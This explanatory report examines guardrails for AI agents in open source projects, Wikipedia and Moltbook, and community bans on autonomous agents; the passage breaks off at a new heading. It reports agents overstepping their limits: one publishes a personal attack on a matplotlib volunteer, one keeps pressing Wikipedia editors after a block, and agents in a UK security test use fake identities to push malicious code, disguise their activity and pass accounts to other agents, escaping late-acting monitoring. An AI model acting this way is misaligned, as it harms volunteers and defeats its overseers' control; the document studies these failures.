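# Guardrails for AI agents that take part in human online communities

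## How AI agents take part in online communities, and who can control them

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, running in software that lets it act over many steps without a person prompting each one. It can post a message, edit a file or send an email. Agents now propose changes to open source code, edit Wikipedia and write on forums, all of which depend mostly on volunteers. A guardrail is any measure that limits what an agent can do or holds someone responsible for what it did, such as a ban, a duty to disclose AI use, a human approval step, a cap on volume, a withheld permission or an identity rule. A case from February 2026 shows why communities want guardrails. A volunteer at matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the volunteer by name. Most of the evidence on guardrails comes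 from code hosting sites, with less from Wikipedia, Reddit and other social media.

### From a language model to a posting account

A model alone only produces text. The software around it provides tools, which are commands that open a browser, change a file or submit a form on a website. When the model's output contains one of these commands, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, which may then produce another command. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it. In ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Barbara Ortutay gave the example that a chatbot helps draft an email, whereas an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it. An agent's operator is whoever sets it up, gives it accounts and keeps it running.

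OpenClaw is a good example because its default files are public. It is free, open source agent software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. People run it on machines they control, and its behaviour depends heavily on plain text files stored there. Bau Lab, in *OpenClaw AI Agents*, calls these files a scaffold that gives a model a lasting identity, memory and capabilities without anyone hard-coding them. The personality file, SOUL.md, sets the agent's character, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the current default, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to have opinions, to disagree with people, and to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. It ends by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The agent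 should tell the user if it changes the file.

Working rules go in a second file. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* covers memory, group chats and what the agent may do without asking. The name causes some confusion because many code projects also keep an AGENTS.md file, in which the project's volunteers write instructions for visiting coding agents. An agent may be working with both files at once, one controlled by its operator and the other by the community.

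According to OpenClaw's *Automation* guide, a scheduler wakes the agent at set times, and a "heartbeat" also gives it a turn every 30 minutes by default. The routine checks in the default rules include unread email and social mentions. The agent can therefore see and answer a hostile forum reply while the operator is asleep.

Finally, the agent needs an account. The operator can register a new one for the agent or give it the login to their own. OpenClaw's default rules allow both. The agent takes part in group chats as itself, but posts on the user's behalf when the user wants it to.

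Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a close copy of Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote on a schedule. An operator first registers each agent and typically claims it in a social media post. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with matching Reddit communities over two weeks and found that the busiest agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments, nearly 20 times as many as the busiest Reddit user.

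### How volunteers review a contribution, and refuse one

On GitHub, the best-known code hosting site, an open source project keeps its code in a repository that anyone can read but only a few people, the maintainers, can change. An outsider who wants to fix something copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a page that shows the proposed lines against the old ones. Automated tests usually run next. A maintainer then reads the change, asks questions or requests edits, and either merges it into the project or closes the request.

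The arrangement assumes that both the contributor and the maintainer are people. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) points to the legal agreements that many projects require, in which contributors vouch for where their code came from, and to the expectation that a contributor can answer a reviewer's questions. The arrangement also assumes that writing a change takes some effort. An agent removes most of that effort, but a maintainer still has to read the code and, after merging it, look after it indefinitely. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Andrea Griffiths reported that AutoGPT, itself an agent project, had around 150 open pull requests in May 2026, a large share of them from agents.

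Maintainers can close an unwanted contributor's pull request, hide their comments, lock the conversation so that outsiders cannot reply, and block the account. They can also switch off pull requests for the whole project, or let only existing collaborators open issues, the threads that hold bug reports. Some projects restricted outside contributions long before agents began taking part. SQLite, a widely used database, accepts bug reports but no outside code.

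Reddit's moderators can likewise remove posts, lock threads and ban accounts within their own forum. On Wikipedia, any editor can undo most edits. Administrators, who are experienced editors the community trusts with extra tools, can also delete a page, protect it against editing, and block an account or an internet address. None of these powers extend beyond the community. An agent that has lost its account can still publish on its own blog, where no moderator can hide or lock anything.

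### One small fix, made four ways

Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever someone leaves the date field blank, and two lines of code that check for a blank would fix it. Mara, who uses the program, wants it fixed. Manita and Amari distinguish four modes of AI contribution, any of which could produce the same two lines.

In AI-assisted contribution, Mara finds the fault and writes the check herself, while a coding tool completes part of a line. In AI-generated contribution, she pastes the bug report into a chatbot, which writes both lines; she reads them and opens the pull request. In semi-autonomous contribution, she tells an agent to fix the bug, and it searches the repository, edits the file, runs the tests and drafts the pull request, then waits for her to submit it. In autonomous contribution, the agent finds the bug report during a scheduled run, writes the fix, opens the pull request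 and replies to the maintainer's questions. Mara approves none of these steps and may not hear about them until days later, if at all.

A maintainer who sees only the two lines cannot tell which of these happened, and has to rely on what the contributor discloses or on hints, such as a reply that arrives within seconds at four in the morning.

The boundary between the semi-autonomous and autonomous modes is also less clear than it looks. Manita and Amari define an autonomous contribution as one without "meaningful" human approval of each action, so the boundary depends on what counts as meaningful. If Mara clicks "approve" on forty pull requests without opening any of them, she has approved each one without reviewing it. The distinction matters because many communities wrote their rules for contributors like Mara. Of the six open source organisations whose policies Manita and Amari compared,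 only matplotlib and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, explicitly addressed autonomous agents. The other four held "the contributor" responsible, which leaves unclear who is responsible for a pull request that no person submitted.

### Five places where a guardrail can sit

People can step in at several points between the model and the reader of a post, and the people at each point have different information.

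| Place | Example of a guardrail | What people there can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to refuse to write a personal attack | Prompts and replies that pass through the company's servers | Where the text ends up; anything at all, if the operator runs a downloaded model |
| Operator and agent software | OpenClaw's default rule that the agent ask before public actions the user did not request | The goal, the personality file, the logs, and drafts before they go out | How readers will take a post; the community's rules, unless someone looks them up |
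| Platform | GitHub's setting that lets a project turn off pull requests | Logins, posting speed, and an account's activity across the whole site | Whether a person approved a post; what the agent does on other sites |
| Community | matplotlib's ban on autonomous agents | The contribution, the discussion around it, and how the contributor answers questions | Who or what is typing, and under what instructions |
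| Law | The EU AI Act's rule that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems | Records that a court or regulator can demand | Most disputes, until someone complains; operators whom nobody can identify |

Nobody in the table sees the whole situation. An operator can read a hostile draft before it is posted but may know nothing about the forum, while a moderator who knows the forum well sees the post only when everyone else does.

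Operators appear to have the most control in principle, but much depends on whether a guardrail is an instruction or an actual limit. OpenClaw's default rules let the agent freely do anything the user asked for, including posting, and require it to ask first only before public actions the user did not request. An operator who once typed "go and contribute to open source projects" has arguably requested every pull request and every reply that follows. The same rules encourage the agent to update AGENTS.md when it learns a lesson, so the agent can rewrite the file that contains the instruction. Withholding an account's password is a stronger guardrail because the agent cannot get around it by reinterpreting its instructions.

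How much a model developer can see depends on the product. When someone plugs a company's model into OpenClaw, the company sees a stream of text and little of what surrounds it. With Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, OpenAI provides the model, the agent software and the computer it runs on, so it can put guardrails both in the model and in the system around it. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists built-in safeguards, access permissions and the approval of actions among the controls.

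Law has the widest reach of these controls but is the slowest to take effect, and it can only be enforced against somebody. Manita and Amari note that an agent cannot legally make promises about code, carry liability that anyone could insure, or put right the harm it causes. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that natural persons be able to oversee an AI system and intervene. However, that article covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes an agent that fixes calendar programs.

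People also mean different things by control, depending on their role. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) analysed 865 posts and 1,868 comments from two Reddit forums, most of them from the first week or so of each forum in early 2026. On the forum about OpenClaw, where people swap advice on running agents, control mostly meant permissions, execution limits and ways to undo a mistake. On the forum about Moltbook, it meant knowing who was really speaking and whether to trust them. One analyst sorted the topics into themes, so the paper's exact percentages deserve little weight. The split is still plausible, because an approval prompt on the operator's screen doesn't tell a reader whether a person wrote the comment.

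### Agents inside people's own accounts

Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Manita and Amari cite the security firm SecurityScorecard's count of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. That count reflects careless setup as much as popularity, and it excludes installations that owners properly closed off.

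Consumer products have since brought agents to people who would not install such software. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and send email, and users can connect it to Google Workspace, bank accounts and other services, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

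OpenAI's Dots arrived three weeks after Muse. The user gives a Dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the Dot then works in the background on its own cloud computer (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Customer figures do not measure how many agents comment on a forum or open a pull request. Many of the household tasks in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are errands, such as chasing a refund or watching for apartments.

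When such an agent does join a community, though, it is harder to notice than a registered bot. A registered bot has its own account, perhaps with a platform label, and a moderator can block it without affecting anyone else. A Dot acts through whatever accounts its user gives it access to. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that it can even sign in to websites with a password manager. Its comments then appear among the user's own, under a name that other members may have known for years. Moderators judge strangers by account age and past contributions, which in this case suggest a human because a human built them up. Platform staff may have slightly more evidence, such as a login from a data centre, but volunteer moderators normally cannot see it. If they block the account, they also shut out the person who owns it.

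Approval steps help to some degree. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that a Dot asks its user before taking sensitive actions. If the product treats a forum comment as sensitive, the user has a chance to read it before it is posted, but other forum members can't check whether this happened. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Since many websites require little more than an email address to open an account, this could give agents identities that moderators can see and block separately, but it could also just increase the number of accounts.

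## Three disputes that agents escalated, 2026

The best-documented disputes so far involve agents with their own accounts, which moderators could see and block. In February an agent attacked the matplotlib volunteer. In March another agent complained publicly about the Wikipedia editors who had blocked it. In July, during a British government security test, an agent invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. In all three cases somebody spotted the contribution and refused it, so the guardrails around the code and the articles mostly worked, but the people who refused the contributions had much less protection.

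### matplotlib, February

Most of the public evidence on the matplotlib case comes from the agent's own posts and from Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer it attacked. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) was the first of four posts he wrote about it on his blog, The Shamblog. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, and by early 2026 its maintainers were struggling to keep up with low-quality contributions from people using coding agents. They had adopted a rule that any new code needs a human in the loop who can show they understand the change.

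The task at the centre of the dispute was small. Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could run slightly faster if it used a different function to stack arrays of numbers. He wrote this up as a "good first issue", a label for tasks that a project sets aside for newcomers. He later explained that describing and timing the fix took longer than making it would have, but that he wanted to give a beginner some practice on code that people use. The label and the human-in-the-loop rule were both guardrails on the task, but they were only text and did not prevent an agent with a GitHub account from opening a pull request.

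MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent with its own GitHub account and blog. In *Two Hours of War*, a log on that blog, Rathbun (2026) reported that it had found three places where the swap was safe, edited three files and measured a 36% speed-up, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

The pull request could have been submitted on either February 10 or February 11, depending on the time zone and on how accurately the agent tracked time. Shambaugh's record of the agent's activity begins on the evening of Tuesday, February 10, and includes the pull request. The agent's log is dated February 11 and places the submission within the previous two hours.

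Shambaugh closed the pull request with a note that the issue was for human contributors. He could apply the rule quickly because the agent had identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. If it had posed as a student, he would have had to review the code and guess whether an agent had written it. Up to this point, the guardrails had worked as matplotlib's maintainers wanted, and the code was not merged.

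The agent then researched Shambaugh. According to its log, it fetched his GitHub profile and listed his contributions to matplotlib. It counted at least seven accepted performance improvements and compared his 25% speed-up, which the project had merged, with its own 36% speed-up, which the project had closed. It used this material to write a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", in which it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh found invented details in the post, along with personal information that the agent had gathered elsewhere on the internet.

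The agent published the post on its own website and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one.

The log ends with a list of next steps, including considering an appeal to matplotlib's other maintainers. Most contributors who think a reviewer got something wrong would start there. The agent considered this option only after publishing the attack. The lessons it recorded included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

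Matplotlib's maintainers controlled the pull request page but not the agent's website. Shambaugh replied on the pull request that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how an unprecedented situation developed. He suggested that contributors who disagree with a decision should first ask for an explanation in a comment. He also wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct, but at that point nobody knew who had deployed this one.

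The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. With help from a reader, Shambaugh used GitHub data to reconstruct the agent's activity, as he described in his third post on The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, in one continuous stretch of 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours in and the apology later in the same stretch, then went on submitting code to other projects.

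By then the dispute had spread well beyond GitHub. Shambaugh had spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, so that people searching for his name would find it. By his rough count, about a quarter of the comments he saw still sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. Readers who saw only the attack plausibly found it convincing. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published a story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It took the story down and admitted the error.

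Meanwhile, the maintainers had reconsidered the speed-up and decided it was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge, whoever had written it. One reader of the blog argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on those grounds. That may be true, but the maintainers reached this view only after further discussion, and the human-in-the-loop rule exists partly to save them from spending that time on an agent's code.

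### The operator and the personality file

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh printed the statement in his fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open source scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. They had also told it to schedule its own reminders to check mentions and answer comments, and to blog often so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages.

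The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This was the only technical limit the operator described, and it protected the operator by preventing the agent from leaking their personal data. The operator also switched among models from several companies, so no single model developer could see everything the agent was doing.

Much of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md resembled OpenClaw's default, but its opening replaced the line about "becoming someone" with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Later instructions were to commit to a view, call things out and champion free speech. The line most relevant to the dispute was "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!", followed by an instruction to the agent not to let humans or AI bully it.

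The file did contain a guardrail, under the heading "The Only Real Rule". The agent was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Most people would recognise a 1,100-word attack on a volunteer as a breach of that rule. However, the rule did not define its terms, and the lines around it let the agent describe its behaviour in other ways, such as pushing back or refusing to stand down. In its log, the agent described the attack as fighting discrimination.

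Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the developer's safety training, and he saw no sign of one. He had earlier pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write this sort of piece when someone asks for it on their websites. A reader replied that nobody would ask outright for a smear. They would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, which a model might well write. This is a good objection, but the case can't settle it, because models from several companies were in rotation and it is unclear whose training would have had to stop the post.

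The operator's messages removed the last check on the agent. When someone commented on a pull request, the agent reported back, and the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". That reply more or less gave permission in advance, so OpenClaw's default rule about asking first would no longer have restrained the agent.

The operator said they did not order the attack or read it before it was posted. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly to its comment on matplotlib, the operator replied, "you should act more professional", and said they gave no other correction.

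The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then went inactive.

### Wikipedia, March

The fullest account of the Wikipedia case is *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. Its author used Claude to help analyse the long discussion pages but wrote the final text personally. In the first week of March, a new account named TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including a competent summary of Long Bets.

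Wikipedia already had rules about bots, but this agent edited at roughly a human pace, and editors worry about older bots mainly because of their speed and volume. Patrollers, the volunteers who review every new article, noticed its writing style and flagged it on March 6. When they questioned it, the agent replied that it ran on Claude and OpenClaw. It then added a notice to its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources.

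The disclosure was voluntary but came only after the patrollers had recognised the writing. It also didn't make the articles acceptable, because Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new articles from scratch. An editor blocked the account.

A blocked Wikipedia account can usually still edit its own talk page, where editors leave messages for one another. Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked there what the agent's purpose had been, in case it was still active. The agent answered at length the next day and named the person it said was its operator.

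That answer raised a problem under another guardrail, Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing a user's real identity. The rule is designed for disclosures made by people, but here it was unclear whether anyone was responsible for the disclosure or whether the name was correct. Editors had used a text string to silence the agent before the block, but the string failed on the talk page, apparently because the operator had changed the code in between.

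The agent then wrote a conduct complaint on its talk page. It cited Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks, objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", and argued that asking who ran it amounted to an attack on a private individual. The block kept it from posting on the noticeboard that handles such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one for it. Wikipedia's administrators responded by revoking its talk page access.

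This was much milder than what MJ Rathbun had done. The agent argued in the community's terms and followed something close to its normal procedure, and a human editor might reasonably object to a slur. But it was still a burden for the volunteers, who had blocked the account for writing articles with AI and now had to deal with its formal complaint.

After the agent lost access to the talk page, it posted on sites where Wikipedia's editors had no authority. On a personal blog hosted by GitHub, it published a post titled "The Interrogation", which called the block "fair" but portrayed the editors who had investigated the agent as hostile. The post left out the complaint that the agent had filed against one of them. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quoted another line from the blog: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." The agent also posted about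 the dispute on Moltbook, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

Agents don't always escalate when a community turns them away. On March 19, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. The account stopped, and the editors blocked it. It had disguised where its connections came from, which made it harder to deal with than TomWikiAssist in that respect, but it did not go after anyone.

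### The UK AI Security Institute's test, July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what attackers could do with new AI models. In one kind of test, an agent has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran this kind of test 122 times in July 2026, with seven models on two networks.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, disclosed that agents had gone beyond the test in 10 of those runs. Between July 25 and 28, they took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

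| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore left the test's scope in about one run in five. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single long effort by one agent, so this rate does not show how often the model pressured people.

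That agent tried to complete its task by getting malicious code into a publicly used open source project, which required a maintainer's approval. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also argued with the maintainer, writing, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

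The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also contacted other people directly and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. In the same incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

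In February, Shambaugh described the attack on him, in security jargon, as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper." The phrase suits the July case better, because the agent in AISI's test concealed both what its code did and who was asking for it, while MJ Rathbun had argued under its own name for matplotlib to merge a harmless speed-up.

AISI had deliberately relaxed some guardrails. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. The public does not get these models in that configuration.

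Other conditions were mistakes or oversights. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt, which misled the agent into treating the task as impossible within its intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. The misconfiguration cannot explain every case, because in some runs agents had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond its intended scope.

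Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people either. AISI had previously been unsure whether models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, needed such an instruction. That training was the remaining guardrail inside the model, and in these runs it did not stop the agents from deceiving people.

Controls outside the model stopped the behaviour, but late. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI concluded that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught the problem sooner, and is now introducing it. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, then worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the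 users they had contacted.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people staying alert. The maintainer could not have known that the messages came from a government test, and had to judge the code and the accounts as they appeared.

### How far each agent acted alone

The evidence for calling the agents "autonomous" differs considerably among these cases. One case involved an unsupervised hobby project with an anonymous operator, another a disclosed AI editor on Wikipedia with a known operator, and the third a security test whose staff could read every transcript.

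In the fourth post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent in the matplotlib dispute wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are personal estimates from the target of the attack, but he set out evidence for each possibility.

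The evidence against a human posing as the agent is strong. The account was active around the clock for 59 hours. It researched Shambaugh and produced consecutive posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand. The agent's posts also have the usual marks of AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a more rambling style and a different kind of apostrophe. Shambaugh still gave a human impostor a 5% chance, partly because no agent was known to have done this before. He also cited an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

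The possibility that the operator typed one line telling the agent to hit back is much harder to rule out. The activity record could look the same in that case, since the agent would still have done the research and writing, and GitHub data doesn't include private messages between the operator and the agent. The agent did comment that guidance about arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, but in the same discussion it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying much on it.

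The rest depends largely on whether one believes the operator. In the operator's favour, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trolling, and there was little reason to expect the post to go viral. Against that, the operator was anonymous, waited six days and offered only what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story taking off, though Shambaugh suspected opportunists with no connection to the agent. His 75% estimate seems reasonable, but it depends partly on how honest he thinks the operator is.

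Even if the agent did act alone, the operator may have written the combative personality in its file, or the agent may have added it through its own edits. "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelling of "amendment" in the free speech line look like human mistakes, while other lines look like AI writing. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had entered the file, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh's best guess was that both had contributed, and he did not give odds for each possibility. If the operator wrote the personality, they were careless about their own instructions. If the agent wrote it, the operator also failed to notice what the agent was turning into, although the file includes an instruction to tell the user about any change.

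The evidence that the agent acted on its own is weaker in the Wikipedia case, even though more is known about who ran it. The operator later said he may have suggested the posts, which would make the most public step in that dispute at least partly his idea. He also apparently changed the agent's code during the dispute, so he was paying some attention. None of this shows who prompted the conduct complaint.

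Some Wikipedia editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was really a bot. One replied that the answer made no difference to what they should do, since they would treat a human pretending to be an agent the same way. That is right for deciding whether to block an account, but the answer matters more for judging whether a better-trained model or a stricter operator would have prevented the posts.

AISI could check the July case far more thoroughly because its staff had the transcripts of all the runs. People had set the agent's goal and removed several restraints, but AISI found that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent chose to invent supporters and pressure a maintainer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without a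 specific instruction to do so.

AISI could not establish how far the agent recognised that the people were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a reasoning trace in which the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" but still treated the developers on it as part of the test. If the agent had good grounds for believing the developers were part of the test, its behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it treats real people.

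In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. They also found that in replays it often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

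## The case for keeping autonomous agents out

Communities that ban autonomous agents don't have to determine whether an agent or its operator decided on an action. Nobody has established this for certain in the case of MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, for example. These communities refuse an agent's contribution because no person is taking part in it, regardless of how good the work is or who gave the instructions. Many of them still let people use AI as a tool.

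### What the bans forbid

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project" as an unacceptable use. That covers opening issues and pull requests, and commenting on GitHub or the project's forum. People may still use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas for a solution, or translate and proofread their own comments.

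Matplotlib's rule was slightly different in late February, when Jehudi (2026) quoted it in a mailing list debate over whether NuttX, an operating system for small devices, should adopt it. It then prohibited posting AI-generated content "via automated tooling such as bots or agents", and also told people not to post AI output as comments. Matplotlib's maintainers have since relaxed the rule for people, particularly those who need help with their English, but not for agents.

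*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) collects shorter versions from other projects. The maintainers of Zed, a code editor, write that "we don't accept contributions from autonomous agents". The maintainers of rust-analyzer, which helps editors make sense of code in the Rust language, allow AI as a tool but require "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI", and they bar people from using autonomous agents to open issues or pull requests. At Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, pull requests "should not be opened or driven by autonomous agents". The word "driven" covers cases where a person opens the pull request but leaves an agent to argue with the reviewers.

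A few projects go much further. The maintainers of Zig, a programming language, accept no AI-generated content at all, whether code or prose.

### Why communities want a ban

The most practical reason to keep agents out is that review time is scarce. Hora and colleagues describe an old bargain in open source, in which a reviewer gives often unpaid attention to a contribution and expects effort from the contributor in return. A submission that took its operator almost no effort breaks that bargain. In *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a discussion among LLVM contributors, one participant wanted a blanket ban on AI because it had been "extractive in terms of limited reviewer and triage resources".

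Agents add to reviewers' workload because they don't need to stop. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who blocked TomWikiAssist, as saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Lebleu thought an agent could cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one using AI. The two best-known cases are weak examples, though, because TomWikiAssist edited at roughly a human pace and MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib one small pull request. The concern about review time depends on the combined effect of many agents, and a cap on volume might address it as well as a ban would.

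One argument for keeping agents out is that even a single excellent contribution does harm if it takes a beginner task meant for a human newcomer. Matplotlib's maintainers set aside well-documented, non-urgent "good first issues" in the hope that the newcomers who fix them will stay, and they close AI-generated pull requests on these issues. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, a scientific software library, bars AI from easy issues because their value is "for a human to learn by doing, and is wasted on an AI". The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* has a similar rule and also bans using agents to automate contributions.

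On this view, MJ Rathbun's speed-up did not matter, because Shambaugh had left the task for a beginner. This is probably the hardest argument to answer, because it gets stronger as models improve. The more small fixes agents can do, the fewer they leave for people who are learning. However, it only justifies reserving certain issues for people, and a project could do that while accepting agents' work on other issues.

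Other maintainers object to talking with software. Hora and colleagues found that 78 of the 281 policies they studied prohibit AI in comments, discussions and reviews, and that such bans are common even among projects that welcome AI-written code. Nix, a tool for installing software, has the rule "Human communication must remain human". Mastodon, a social network, generally discourages AI-assisted contributions to its code. Its maintainers say they want to reinforce "the importance of genuine human interaction" (Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*).

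One reply to Poddoku's *Beyond "Loop Engineering"*, a post on a forum about sustaining open source, described a project that requires a person to write all messages, even commit messages, the short notes attached to each saved change. A person must also open every issue and pull request. An agent can't meet this objection by writing better, because the project objects to agents writing these messages at all.

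The last argument is that codes of conduct are hard to enforce against agents. Enforcement depends on moderators being able to warn someone who cares about losing their place in the community, and with an agent it's unclear who is being warned. Lebleu asked TomWikiAssist whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia or whether it had decided to on its own. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) complained that this was "a question about agency" and had nothing to do with policy. But the editors needed to know whose behaviour they were trying to change. If the operator had given the instruction, a warning to the agent would not have reached the person responsible. If the agent had decided for itself, nobody in the discussion could have made a promise and been expected to keep it.

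Blocking an agent's account removes that participant, but it may not teach the operator anything, and the operator may be able to register another account within minutes. Supporters of a ban conclude that a community shouldn't admit participants it can't discipline. This argument is strong against an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose anonymous operator told it not to ask before replying, but much weaker when a known person reads the agent's work and takes responsibility for it.

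### How maintainers enforce a ban

Enforcement usually begins when someone suspects that a contribution is automated. Matplotlib's maintainers flag low-value contributions that they believe are AI-generated. At Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, maintainers label a pull request or issue "maybe automated" if no human appears to be involved, and it closes automatically after three days unless a person responds.

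Once maintainers decide that an agent sent a contribution, they close it, often without reviewing it. The maintainers of rqlite, a database, reserve the right to close AI slop, meaning low-quality AI output produced in bulk, "without comment". A ban saves the most time at this step, because maintainers don't need to work out whether the code is correct.

Maintainers can then block the account. The oxc project, which makes JavaScript tools, bans contributors who repeatedly submit low-quality AI work. DSPy, a library for building software on language models, warns that it may permanently ban any account that submits bot-generated contributions. After blocking an account, maintainers can report it to GitHub, which has authority over the whole site. Matplotlib's maintainers mention both bans and reports for users who harm the project or its community through irresponsible use of AI.

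The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, take the unusual extra step of putting people who submit bad AI work on a public "denouncement list". The list blocks their future contributions, and other projects can use it too.

Maintainers don't have to go through all the steps. In February, Shambaugh closed a pull request from the agent MJ Rathbun but held off on banning it, even after it had attacked him.

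Some maintainers also try to stop the agent before it submits anything. The contribution rules of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, instruct fully autonomous agents to stop and to update their memory to exclude the project in future. This works only with agents that read and follow the rules.

### How common the bans are

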